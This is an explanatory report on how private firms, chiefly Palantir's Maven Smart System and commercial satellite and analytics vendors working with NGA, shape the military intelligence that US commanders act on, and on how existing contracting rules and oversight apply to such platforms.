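# Private firms and the production of military intelligence: how AI platforms collect, fuse, rank and display what soldiers act on

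## What is handed over to private firms

Military intelligence is the work of finding out what an adversary has and where, and what it is likely to do next. Armed forces now do much of this work with sensors and software that private companies build, own or run. Artificial intelligence (AI) sorts a growing share of the material before an officer looks at it. Much of the public evidence concerns one system, the Maven Smart System (MSS), which the US data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. MSS combines reports from many sources on a digital map, which military staff use to follow a war and to choose what to strike.

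### From the sensor to the screen

Suppose a satellite photographs a stretch of desert where an enemy crew has parked a missile-launcher truck. Taking the picture is collection. A computer-vision model (software that recognises kinds of object in images) then marks one patch of the picture as probably a launcher. This output is a detection, and MSS shows it inside a yellow box, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The platform next has to combine the detection with other information about the same place, perhaps a radar signal, an intercepted radio call and yesterday's drone video, to form one account of one launcher. This is fusion. The region holds thousands of other objects, so the software or its users must put them in order, which is ranking. The last step is display, when an officer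 sees a symbol on a map and an entry on a list.

The launcher example is invented, but real systems perform the functions it describes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how US forces used MSS in the air campaign that began on 28 February 2026. The system combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into a shared operational picture. Commanders could then ask for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and have the system rank them by strategic importance. CSIS recounts public Pentagon demonstrations in which a user selects a detected target and compares the forces near enough to attack it by distance, fuel and time to strike. The same user can order the strike and watch its effects on the same screen.

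That screen combines two older procedures, the intelligence cycle and the targeting process. In the intelligence cycle, a commander says what information is needed, units use sensors to collect it, specialists make the raw data readable, and analysts work out what it means and report back. The answer usually prompts another question. The targeting process starts from what the commander wants to achieve. Staff look for objects or people whose loss would serve that aim and propose them for attack, a step called target nomination. Others check what or who each proposed target is and whether the law and the commander's orders permit an attack. Planners choose a weapon, someone with the authority approves the attack, a unit strikes, and analysts assess the damage.

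Before MSS, staff moved information between these stages by hand. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at a Palantir conference in March 2026 that commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems. *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), from the US defence technology news site DefenseScoop, quotes his description of the new routine: "left click, right click, left click. Magically, it becomes a detection." The detection then moves into a workflow, the software proposes courses of action, and the user picks one. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the video of the talk was an "extended Palantir commercial" that left out much of what the platform does, and that viewers had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war.

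In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), a former senior official said that a system that shows where things are and a system through which commanders direct forces are "two fundamentally different things". The official thought that MSS might move from proposing targets for people to review towards running the targeting itself. A firm that supplies the system showing where things are influences what an officer believes about the battlefield. If it also supplies the command system, its design choices affect the options the officer considers in response.

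Armed forces accept this because they lack enough people to do the work any other way. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used MSS in its Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024 to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the Iraq war, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. An exercise is easier than a war, and CSIS gives no error rate for either group. But even if the true saving were a tenth as large, few commanders would give it up. Using the software for work that soldiers used to do also brings in the firms that write and run it.

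### Epistemic delegation

In July 2026, Yilma Makonnen, a master's student in security studies at Georgetown University, proposed calling this arrangement "epistemic delegation", where "epistemic" means having to do with knowledge. In Small Wars Journal's *Epistemic Delegation* (2026), he defined it as what happens when states "rely on private systems to produce, organize, and interpret the operational knowledge" behind military decisions. Older arguments about contractors, including private military companies, were mostly about delegating actions such as training, guarding, transport and fighting, while Makonnen is concerned with delegating perception and interpretation.

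Makonnen describes four mechanisms, and the example of the launcher in the desert helps to distinguish them. Information filtering determines what enters the operational picture. If nobody has connected a particular radar feed to the platform, or if the platform gives that feed little weight, the launcher may never appear. Prioritisation ranks what does enter. A launcher ranked fortieth on a list is visible in principle, but a tired officer with ten minutes may never reach it. He argues that because attention is scarce in war, a system that directs attention also steers judgement, even where a person makes every formal decision.

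An AI platform may give an officer a clearer view than any predecessor had and still be opaque to legislators and auditors, who cannot find out how it weighed its inputs or why one option looked better than another. Dependence grows with use. A military can audit, limit or drop a peripheral tool without much difficulty. Once the tool is central to targeting and intelligence, any restriction risks making the military less effective, and officials become reluctant to impose one.

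Makonnen does not claim that firms replace commanders or governments, or that software alone decides when to use force. He also does not regard the systems as harmful in themselves, since they may make targeting more precise and their logs may leave a better record than scattered paperwork did. He favors stricter oversight the closer a system comes to targeting, so a program that ranks threats would face more of it than one for logistics or administration.

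His argument is conceptual and rests on public reporting, chiefly about Palantir's work in Ukraine. He did not test a platform or identify a decision that changed because of how a company's software filtered or ranked the evidence. It is therefore plausible that these mechanisms influence decisions, but the extent of their influence is unknown.

A second difficulty is that the term tends to hide how much would happen without private firms. A platform written entirely by government engineers would still filter and rank information, as a sergeant did when deciding which pins to put in a paper map. Opacity also comes only partly from companies. Makonnen traces it to proprietary software, classified arrangements and wartime urgency, and a state produces the last two on its own. Private supply plainly adds trade secrecy and dependence on an outside party with its own commercial interests. The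 rest comes from automation, or from the fact that nobody can look at a whole war at once.

### Who supplies what

Private firms have different kinds of control over the intelligence picture. Some own the sensors. Maxar Technologies operates its own imaging satellites and sells the images. In 2022 its chief technology officer told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's imagery, and Maxar has launched more satellites since. Such a company influences collection, the earliest step, because analysts cannot detect a launcher in an image that was never taken or that its owner would not sell.

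Palantir is the leading example of a platform builder. Its software takes in data from other people's sensors, arranges them according to an ontology (the set of categories and relationships by which a platform sorts data), and provides the map, the lists and the buttons. It is less clear who owns the result. Stanley called MSS "Palantir's software-as-a-service product", which usually means that the vendor keeps the software and the customer pays for access. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a Marine Corps message of October 2026 described the same system as government-owned and contractor-operated. The message also called it a commercial software platform, with data and interfaces that belong to the Defense Department. Both descriptions can be true of different parts of the system, but neither establishes who owns the code that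 fuses and ranks the data.

Another group of firms makes AI models. Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, which reads and writes text, became available on classified US networks through Palantir's software after the two companies announced a partnership in November 2024. The Pentagon and Anthropic came into dispute in early 2026 over limits on the model's use. Such models let analysts ask questions in ordinary English. They can also process thousands of detections and look for patterns over time, a former technology chief for Maven told the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book on the project CSIS draws on. This is interpretation, which comes much later in the intelligence cycle than marking a truck in an image.

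All of this runs on computers provided by cloud hosts. Amazon Web Services is one of four such companies the Pentagon chose in 2022 for a shared cloud contract. DefenseScoop's accounts of MSS mention commercial cloud infrastructure and its costs but don't name a host, so Amazon is an example here, not Maven's confirmed host. A host influences whether the map loads, how fast, and in which places, but does not choose what appears on it.

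An officer who types a question about launchers into such a system may be relying on all four kinds of company at once. The government also does some of the work. After 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, was responsible for producing the computer-vision models, and military users confirm or reject the models' labels. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that his side develops algorithms and that operational users then rebuild the process around them. The government therefore delegates only part of the work to companies, and how much it delegates varies from one step to the next.

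### Project Maven, 2017 to 2026

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 for a narrower purpose, which was to have software point out the moments worth watching in drone video. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more video than analysts could watch, and some of it went unseen. DefenseScoop reported that Stanley, who once led the project, said in his public demonstration of MSS in March 2026 that people who stare at screens for 16 hours "get tired, they get distracted, they miss things".

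Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested against the company's part in military AI. Palantir stepped in soon afterwards and has been the main industry partner ever since. Over the following years the work spread from finding objects in video to fusing data, tracking targets and recommending weapons. Accounts of this period often use "Maven" for both Project Maven and MSS. Klare, for example, treats MSS as a new name for the original project. CSIS more helpfully distinguishes between them. It uses "Project Maven" for a programme with several lines of work, including the models that recognise targets, and "MSS" for the platform that displays the models' output alongside much else.

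In 2022 the Biden administration divided responsibility for the project. NGA took the imagery work, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) paid for the MSS licences and managed the text functions, and the undersecretary for intelligence took on some duties. That October, Demarest (2022) reported in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* that an official blamed Congress for delaying the transition. For the next four years, NGA oversaw the models that produced the detections, while CDAO paid for the software that displayed them.

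Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg tried to end this arrangement with a memo of 9 March 2026. He ordered that MSS become a program of record by the end of September, which would give it a dedicated funding line and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. He also ordered the transfer of administration and oversight from NGA to the CDAO. heise online's *Palantir*, citing Reuters, reports that he allowed 30 days for the move. Another of the memo's almost two dozen instructions moved every MSS contract to an existing Army agreement with the company.

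The label "program of record" is confusing here because Palantir had already announced in 2024 that NGA's Maven became one in 2023. When DefenseScoop asked how the two transitions differed, the Pentagon declined to answer, citing operational security.

Opinions differ on what the new status changes. Virginia Burger, an analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told DefenseScoop that it puts MSS in "as permanent a position as a program can get". Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought the armed services needed the signal of formal status before they would organise training and maintenance. But she also believed Maven had grown so fast because it had little structure, and wondered whether the new status would stifle it. The US military was already using the platform in every combatant command, the large headquarters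 that run its operations by region or function, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

### Users, data and money

The published figures for MSS mix counts, estimates and plans, and they have dated quickly.

| Measure | Figure | Date | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | More than 20,000 | May 2025 | Reported count |
| Users | About 50,000 | January 2026 | Pentagon official's statement |
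| Users | Roughly 80,000 | Spring 2026 | Outside estimate |
| Users | More than 100,000 | September 2026 | Pentagon official's statement |
| Data sources, Central Command only | 179 | 2024 | Journalist's reporting |
| Data streams, whole system | "Thousands" | Fiscal 2027 budget papers | Official description |
| Contract ceiling | $480 million over five years | May 2024 | Contract |
| Contract ceiling | Nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 | May 2025 | Contract |
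| Budget for MSS | More than $1.5 billion | Fiscal 2027 | Request to Congress |

CSIS estimated 80,000 users by starting from the 2025 count and applying Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months. The inference was sound, since the same arithmetic gives about 50,000 for January 2026, the number that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, gave at a conference in September. Harper reported that Mazol also gave a later figure at the event, of more than 100,000, which exceeds the CSIS estimate. Mazol attributed the increase to the war with Iran. When the Pentagon signed the May 2024 contract, the plan was for thousands of users at five combatant commands, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024).

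None of these numbers measures how much people rely on the system. Someone who opens the map once a month to check on supply trucks counts the same as a targeting officer who uses it all night. The war figures do not measure this either. Stanley said that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, but "helped" could mean that the software nominated a target or only that it put the target on a map. The two data figures cannot be compared to show growth, because one counts sources at a single command and the other counts streams across the whole system.

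A contract ceiling is the most the government may order, and actual spending can stay well below it. The budget line that contains MSS, called Mission Command Applications, was a little over $103 million in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Pentagon asked for more than $2 billion, and it planned to ask for more than $1.9 billion in each of the next four years, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). The line also pays for engineering, cloud computing and other vendors that build applications on top of MSS, so Palantir would not receive all of it. Still, the request for that single year is larger than the whole contract ceiling the Pentagon had set through 2029. It remains a request, and Congress decides what the Pentagon may spend.

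Some of the expansion has since taken effect. On 1 October the Marine Corps began offering MSS accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the commands its licence covers, on any network they are allowed to use. Among allied buyers, NATO has used its own version since 2025, and Poland signed a contract for MSS in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

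It is less clear whether the Pentagon finished Feinberg's transfer by the September deadline. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026), published in late November, still refers to a directive to turn the platform into a program of record and does not report that this had happened. The office in charge, the CDAO, became the Super Intelligence Office after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanley, who still heads it, said that existing programmes and partnerships would continue without interruption. The office also removed most of its senior posts from its public website. An anonymous source told Vincent that Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer directed the MSS programme, and Pentagon spokespersons would not say who did.

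## How this differs from earlier military contracting

Governments hired private companies to help fight wars long before companies sold them AI. During the US wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, contractors guarded diplomats and convoys, trained police and soldiers, drove fuel trucks, repaired weapons and interrogated prisoners. Firms that do the armed and military part of this work are usually called private military and security companies. The dispute over these firms influenced the rules that now apply when the Pentagon buys help with intelligence.

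### Guards, trainers and interrogators

In September 2007, guards from the US firm Blackwater opened fire in a Baghdad square and killed at least 14 civilians. The case combined most of what critics disliked about private security companies. The guards worked for the State Department, so the military commanders responsible for the city did not control them. An order from the former occupation authority had placed contractors outside the jurisdiction of Iraqi courts, and lawyers disagreed about whether the relevant US criminal statute covered guards who did not work for the military. The State Department paid the company to keep diplomats alive, and that arrangement gave Blackwater little reason to care how many Iraqis its guards frightened or shot.

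Economists study this kind of problem in principal-agent theory. A principal pays an agent to act for it, but the agent has its own interests and the principal cannot observe everything it does. Suppose the agent can save g by cutting a corner, the principal has a chance p of finding out, and discovery would cost the agent L in fines or lost business. An agent who cares only about money will cut the corner whenever g is greater than p × L. The principal can inspect more often, which raises p, or increase the penalty, which raises L. It can also choose agents whose goals are similar to its own, which is one reason to hire former soldiers.

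For guards, drivers and trainers, p was often low, but their work left traces. People could see whether a convoy had arrived, and a shooting left bodies and witnesses. Makonnen makes a similar point in Small Wars Journal about aid to partner forces, where officials check the weapons transferred, equipment delivered, training given and money spent. He calls these checks imperfect, but they suit visible support.

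Interrogation by contractors was harder to check than guarding or driving. The US firm CACI supplied interrogators to Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, where soldiers abused detainees in 2003. The interrogators worked behind closed doors and produced information that a reader elsewhere could not easily test. In that respect, interrogation resembles the work of a data platform more closely than those other jobs do.

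### What the rules reserve for the state

In 2008 Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) completed the Montreux Document on private military and security companies, and seventeen states agreed on it. *Defining State Responsibility for Private Military Security Companies (PMSCs)* (Buzatu and Siebens, 2024) traces it to years of expert dialogue and negotiation. The document restates 27 international obligations of states, companies and their staff in armed conflict and adds 73 good practices for states, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Swiss Initiative comes alive*. It creates no new legal duties. The ICRC's *Montreux Document in a Nutshell* presents it as correcting the belief that these companies work in a legal vacuum.

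The document's examples of military and security services include armed guarding, operating weapons systems, holding prisoners and training local forces. The list is open-ended, so a firm that runs a targeting platform might be covered. The document's clearest limit on outsourcing concerns work that the law of war explicitly assigns to state officials, such as commanding a prisoner-of-war camp. That law does not explicitly reserve map-making or sorting reports for officers, though people who plan an attack must still do everything feasible to verify the target.

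US policy has a more general test. A 1998 statute defines an inherently governmental function as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011), the Office of Federal Procurement Policy's Policy Letter 11-01, turned that definition into guidance. About 30,000 people had sent the office a form letter asking it to reserve more work for government staff, including all intelligence activities. The office added combat and some kinds of security to its list of reserved functions, but for intelligence it reserved only the "direction and control of intelligence and counter-intelligence operations". The definition normally excludes gathering information and giving advice.

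OFPP set two tests for work that is not on the list. Under the first, work is inherently governmental if by its nature it exercises the sovereign powers of the United States, as arresting a person does. Under the second, which concerns discretion, work is inherently governmental if the person doing it can commit the government to one course of action among several, unless existing guidance both limits the range of choices and gives officials meaningful oversight. A contractor may develop options and emphasise certain conclusions, provided an official can override them. But the contractor's role must not be so large, or its product so close to the final one, as to "effectively preempt" the official's decision. Approval also must not be a "rubber stamp" by an official who depends completely on the contractor's superior knowledge.

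OFPP addressed its letter to civilian agencies. The Pentagon buys under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which the Trump administration rewrote in 2025. The law firm Schwabe's *Part 7—Acquisition Planning* (2025), a marked-up comparison of the old and new texts, shows that the regulation still bans outsourcing inherently governmental work and still lists directing and controlling intelligence operations as such work. An official must still state in writing that a contract includes no such work, emphasizing how far the contract would restrict officials' discretion, responsibility or accountability. A memo from the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Defense Department, made the revised text binding on military contracting officers from 1 February 2026 (*Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 7*). These rules may not be permanent,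 because a June 2026 proposal described in Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* would make any section that no statute requires expire after four years unless regulators renewed it.

### Applying the test to a platform

In the case of the platform that ranked the desert launcher fortieth, a commander chooses what the satellites photograph and where analysts look next, so the company that built the software is not directing an intelligence operation. The ranking is a recommendation that the officer can ignore, and it does not commit the government to anything. The platform therefore clearly complies with the rules as they are worded.

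The rule against contractors preempting officials' decisions is harder to satisfy. OFPP told agencies to consider whether time pressure or the operational environment would weaken their control over a contractor, and warned that if so, the government might have to do the work itself. In a campaign as fast as the one against Iran, an officer with only a few minutes for each target and no other source of information about the region has the authority to override the platform's ranked list but little basis for doing so. Whether the platform preempts the decision therefore depends on how many staff check the ranking, what they check it against and how often they change it.

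The test also may not apply, because the regulation covers contracts for services and the Pentagon describes MSS as a "software-as-a-service product," which could arguably count as either a service or a product. Even if the test applies, an official writes the determination when the government drafts or changes the statement of work. A vendor could change a ranking rule in a routine software update without changing the statement of work, and so without prompting a new determination.

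Some commenters on OFPP's draft had proposed a "principal-agent" test that would have handled this better. It would have reserved for government employees any function where outsourcing created serious risks because the government could not be sure of controlling the work. OFPP rejected the test because it thought it would identify much the same functions as the other tests and would confuse agencies. That was reasonable for guards and accountants, but the tests give different results for a ranking platform, which makes no decisions on the government's behalf yet is unusually hard for the government to supervise.

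In the existing scheme, a targeting platform probably fits best in the category of work that OFPP calls "closely associated" with inherently governmental functions. Agencies may outsource such work, but they must set out acceptable ranges of decisions in the contract, assign enough qualified staff to watch the contractor, and deal with conflicts of interest. OFPP's examples do not include intelligence analysis, but they are only illustrative, so an official could already treat a targeting platform this way.

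### Delegating perception

Principal-agent theory helps to explain why Makonnen's contrast between delegating action and delegating perception might matter. To catch an agent cutting corners, the principal needs some information about events that does not come from the agent. An officer who hires a driver can look to see whether the truck has arrived. But when a firm supplies the officer's view of events, the officer needs a separate source to check the firm's work.

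The chance of discovering a mistake, p, is lowest when the platform omits something. If it marks a water tanker as a launcher, somebody may open the image and notice. But a real launcher that it leaves out has no entry to open, so staff may learn of the mistake only when the launcher fires. Even then, they may blame the weather, the satellite's orbit or the enemy's skill at hiding.

But none of this requires AI. Human contractors who analyze images for an army are also agents who supply their principal's view of events, and the United States employed large numbers of them.

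### Contract analysts before AI

After the Cold War the US intelligence agencies lost staff and faced limits on hiring, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 they filled the gaps with contractors. In fiscal 2007 they had about 100,000 civilian and military staff, and contractors made up 27% of the total workforce, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Intelligence Community and Its Use of Contractors* (2015). That implies roughly 37,000 contractors. Of those in mission-related roles, about 19% supported analysis and production, which would be some 7,000 people, and 27% supported collection and operations. More than half were brought in for expertise the agencies lacked.

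These figures are rough. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found the inventories of eight civilian intelligence organisations too inconsistent to show how many such contractors there were or why the agencies used them. A slide attributed to a senior intelligence procurement official suggested that 70% of the intelligence budget might go on contracts, but contracts pay for hardware as well as people. The outsourcing was publicly known by 2008, when the journalist Tim Shorrock and the legal scholar Simon Chesterman both published critical studies of it.

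The closest precedent for Project Maven was the use of contractors to watch drone video. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The private firms tracking terror targets at heart of US drone wars* (2015) identified ten companies that had supplied imagery analysts to the US government in the previous five years. It estimated that about one in ten of the people processing data from drones and spy planes was not in the military. One company, Zel Technologies, provided more than 100 analysts to Air Force special operations under a contract worth $12 million in its first year. The Bureau could not see the CIA's contracts, which were classified.

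The analysts watched live footage and helped uniformed colleagues decide whether the people in it were enemies or civilians. One told the Bureau that mistaking a woman with a broom for an armed fighter could have "dire consequences". *Reaping the rewards* (2015), the Bureau's longer account, quotes an intelligence contractor as saying, "When you mess up, people die". Only military personnel could take the final targeting decision. But almost all the contractors were former military, and they often knew the work better than serving analysts, whom the armed forces moved frequently from post to post. One contractor said that experienced colleagues often acted as a "right-hand man" to the officers in charge, who relied on them to make better decisions.

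Officials had also considered whether money might affect what contractors reported. After a US attack killed Afghan villagers in February 2010, the Army's Special Operations Command asked whether civilian screeners had a "potential conflict of interest", according to the Los Angeles Times (2011). The command suggested that a contractor might avoid a definite call for fear of legal liability or damage to the contract. In principal-agent theory, such vagueness would count as shirking. Timothy McHale, the general who investigated the attack, agreed that a contractor had a corporate interest separate from the military's. But he found that nothing the screeners did or failed to do had made the outcome worse.

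Private employees were therefore interpreting the battlefield for US commanders more than fifteen years before Makonnen wrote. His contrast fairly describes the public argument, which was mostly about armed contractors, but not everything that contractors did. If something has changed, it is the move from contract analysts to platforms.

### An analyst and a platform compared

An officer who doubts a contract analyst in the same room can ask why the analyst identified an object as a rifle. The Air Force told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that its own staff supervised contractors in real time. A user of the Maven Smart System can open a detection, look at the image and reject the label, which for a single object may be a better check than a colleague's word. A ranking is harder to question. The officer can see that a launcher is ranked fortieth, but the engineers who could explain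 the order, some of whom work at Palantir, are not there to ask.

A bigger difference is that one choice can affect many more decisions. In 2015 US drones and surveillance aircraft gathered 1,100 hours of video a day. An analyst who watched one feed for an eight-hour shift saw less than 1% of that day's video, so one person's bad habit could do only limited harm. A setting in a shared platform affects every screen that relies on it.

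Automation can cause everyone who relies on the same software to make the same mistake. Suppose three analysts each have a 10% chance of missing a launcher under a certain kind of netting. If they look separately and their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If three officers instead rely on a single model that misses such a launcher 10% of the time, all three will miss it one time in ten. The true gap is smaller, because real analysts learn from the same instructors and share some blind spots. Shared software is also easier to correct, because engineers can fix a bad setting everywhere at once, while retraining a hundred analysts takes much longer.

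Ownership of the method, by contrast, depends on who supplies the system. Most contract analysts had learned their craft in the military, through training that the government had paid for and could inspect, change and teach to others. A software company has commercial reasons to keep its methods from competitors, and it may also keep them from its customer. MSS is a mixed case, because the government oversaw the detection models but may not own the rest of the code.

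Contract analysts were also easier to replace than a platform is. A command that disliked its supplier could wait for the contract to end and hire another firm, whose analysts would use the same screens. It would lose some experience, but the work could continue. Under OFPP's guidance, an agency should have enough skilled staff to continue a mission-critical function with its own people, another contractor or both if the supplier fails. If MSS saves as many staff as the Army's exercises suggested, those who remain would be too few to do the work by hand, so the Army would meet that standard only if it had another platform ready or could run MSS without the vendor.

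The last difference is that it is harder to identify whose judgement shaped the intelligence. McHale could examine what particular screeners had done in 2010. On a platform, an officer still signs the target nomination and a user may have confirmed the detection, but nobody signs off on the order of the list or on what it leaves out. Those result from earlier choices by people at the company and in government, who did not have this launcher in mind. Good logs would help, because a record of what each officer saw is more reliable than a tired screener's memory. To find out who was responsible for the ranking, an investigator would also need a record of who chose the settings and why.

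These differences make the number of contractors a less useful warning sign than it once was. Laura Dickinson, a specialist in military contracting at George Washington University, told the Bureau in 2015 that the problem was the ratio of contractors to government staff, not that some contractors analysed imagery. If that ratio ballooned, she said, oversight could break down and the ban on contractors making targeting decisions could become meaningless. From 2011 Congress also required the intelligence agencies to report each year how many contractors they planned to use. But a command that replaced 100 contract analysts with a software licence would report fewer contractors, even as one company's choices affected more of what its officers saw.

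## Firms that own the sensors

The contractors who watched drone video for the Air Force in 2015 worked with the military's own footage. Commercial satellite firms own the cameras that take their images, and some now sell interpretation along with the images.

### Pictures, radar and radio

Optical satellites photograph reflected sunlight, so they can't photograph the ground at night or through cloud. Planet Labs, a San Francisco firm, has more than 200 satellites and can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day, according to *Blind Spots* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026). Vantor, formerly Maxar, takes sharper pictures of fewer places. A pixel in Planet's daily images covers about three metres of ground, so a 12-metre launcher truck is about four pixels long. A pixel from Vantor's best satellites covers 30 centimetres, so the same truck is 40 pixels long and an analyst has some chance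 of telling it from a fuel tanker.

Radar satellites send microwave pulses towards the ground, record the echoes at many points along the orbit, and combine them into one image. This technique, synthetic aperture radar, works at night and through cloud. The images are grainy, and a truck may appear only as a cluster of bright dots, so radar often shows that something has arrived without showing what it is.

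A third kind of satellite detects radio transmissions. The US firm HawkEye 360 flies its satellites in groups of three, and each records when a signal arrives. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so if a signal reaches one satellite ten microseconds before another, the transmitter is three kilometres nearer to the first. That difference places the transmitter somewhere on a curve across the Earth's surface. Comparing arrival times with the third satellite gives another curve, and the transmitter lies where the curves cross. The method locates the radio, which may not be next to a launcher, and it finds nothing if the crew does not transmit.

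### How someone orders a picture

Tasking, or ordering a new image, starts when an officer or analyst specifies a place, a period and the kind of image needed. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of NGA, said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025) that a simpler interface cut the time needed to write a request from 60 minutes to five in tests during two military exercises in 2024.

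NGA then weighs the request against others and against national priorities. A joint centre staffed by NGA and the Space Force checks whether the government already has the image, or can get it from its own satellites, before anyone pays a company. A firm that gets the job has to fit it in among its other customers' orders, and a large enough customer can displace the rest. In October 2001, CJR recounts, the Pentagon bought all the available tasking on the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan in high resolution.

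The satellite then has to pass over the place in usable light and send the image to a ground station, where software corrects it and matches it to a map. The wait for an image can be minutes or days, depending on the weather, the number of satellites and the customer's place in the queue, and faster software cannot bring the next satellite overhead any sooner. NGA's deputy director, Markham, wants AI to shorten the later part of the process, so that information reaches analysts in minutes instead of hours, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*.

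Many users never order new images and only search existing ones. NGA's web service for searching this geospatial intelligence (GEOINT), Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery (G-EGD), had more than 400,000 users and delivered more than 325 million unclassified images in 2024, Whitworth said. NGA's *Contract Announcements* show that Maxar won the contract for G-EGD's successor in August 2024, so a company that owns satellites also provides the portal officials use to find images.

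Commercial satellite images don't show everything. Some requests for images go unmet because they rank too low. Many optical satellites also cross a given place at about the same local time each day, so a crew that moves at night and hides its launcher by mid-morning can stay out of the archive. Company policy limits coverage too, and Vantor has long declined to distribute pictures of US or allied bases, according to SpaceWar. An empty patch on an officer's map could therefore mean either that images showed nothing there or that no satellite photographed the area. Photographs can also mislead, as when Russia painted the outlines of bombers on its runways, according to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*.

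### One sensor directs another

No operator can point its sharpest cameras everywhere, so analysts use one sensor's finding to aim the next, a practice called tipping and cueing. For example, a radio satellite picks up a transmission in the desert. A radar satellite then looks at that spot and finds a metal object, and an optical satellite photographs the object in enough detail for someone to identify it. Each step narrows the search, so the expensive sensor is used only on the most likely places.

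Early choices also determine what evidence is available later. Suppose ten launchers are hiding in a region and six of their crews use radios. The radio satellites find those six, radar follows up, and analysts confirm five. Every confirmed launcher in the file belongs to a crew that transmitted. An analyst searching the file for patterns could reasonably conclude that launcher crews use their radios and that listening is the best way to find them. Radar never followed up on the four silent crews, and more tasking of the same kind will strengthen the mistaken belief.

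The obvious remedy is to direct some collection at places that no sensor has flagged. Planet's daily sweep partly does this because it doesn't wait for a request, but its images may be too coarse to reveal a launcher under a net. Intelligence staff have always had this problem, but automation could make it worse, because Whitworth expects AI models that combine images and text to help direct collection as well as analysis. A model that misses a kind of object would then also influence where satellites are aimed next.

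### From buying pictures to buying conclusions

Governments used to buy images from these firms and have their own analysts study them. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) now buys the analysis through two contracts called Luno. It chose 10 vendors for the $290 million Luno A in September 2024 (NGA, 2024) and 13 for the $200 million Luno B in January 2025 (NGA, 2025). Both contracts run for five years, and the vendors compete for individual orders.

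By July 2025 NGA had placed six orders worth about $71 million in total, 14% of the combined ceiling. The largest, at $24.4 million, went to BlackSky, which operates its own satellites, to detect aircraft, ships, ground equipment and railcars at chosen sites and report changes. Ursa Space Systems won $21 million to identify objects and send alerts when they moved, and another $13.8 million for a tracker that Whitworth described as covering oil production and storage. NV5 Geospatial is supplying human geography information for $4.5 million. In May 2026 Sandra Auchter, who heads the agency's commercial operations, said she was shocked that 85 to 90% of the Luno awards so far used some form of AI, according to Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA’s Commercial Chief Says*.

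NGA gets more reporting than its own staff could produce, in a form it can share. Via Satellite's *Enabled by AI, NGA Director Focused on Mission, Transformation, and Workforce* (2026) reports that when China said in late 2025 that debris had hit its space station, NGA used a commercial analytics contract to confirm this "within hours". SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) reports that Major General Paul Lynch, a NATO intelligence official, praised Luno as a model for using commercial intelligence. Lynch also said that recent intelligence failures in support of Ukraine were "almost never collection failures" and came from poor integration of what allies already had. If he is right, buying more images or analysis would not have prevented most of them.

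The drawback is that the buyer has less to check. An agency that buys a picture of an airfield can count the aircraft in it, but one that buys only the count must either obtain the picture to check it or trust the firm. A second firm's count is useful, though less so if both firms worked from the same image. NGA did not explain in its July 2025 announcement how it checks Luno deliveries. Competition gives NGA some leverage, since a vendor with a poor record can lose the next order, but only if NGA finds the errors.

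NGA has other ways to test commercial products. Between 2018 and May 2025 it signed 53 agreements to try a product or service at no cost, and more than a dozen led to a contract or a research agreement. It also began accrediting AI models. Whitworth announced the first two in May 2025, one used in NGA's part of Maven and the other developed by another part of the intelligence community. He did not connect either to Luno. A year later the agency had set new AI standards for handling satellite data, according to ExecutiveGov.

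### Intelligence without human hands

In June 2025 Whitworth said that some of NGA's own intelligence products now reached readers with no person involved in making or sending them. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that the agency puts a border around each one with the words "machine-generated GEOINT". Whitworth wanted military commanders, the defense secretary and the president to know what they were reading so they could ask further questions.

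The label is more specific than a general warning because it includes a table showing whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the product, or both. Software fills in the table for each product. Readers can see some of how the product was made, but a commander can't tell from the table how often the machine is wrong about launchers. An NGA spokesperson could not release the template or its full wording, and Whitworth did not say how many products carried the label.

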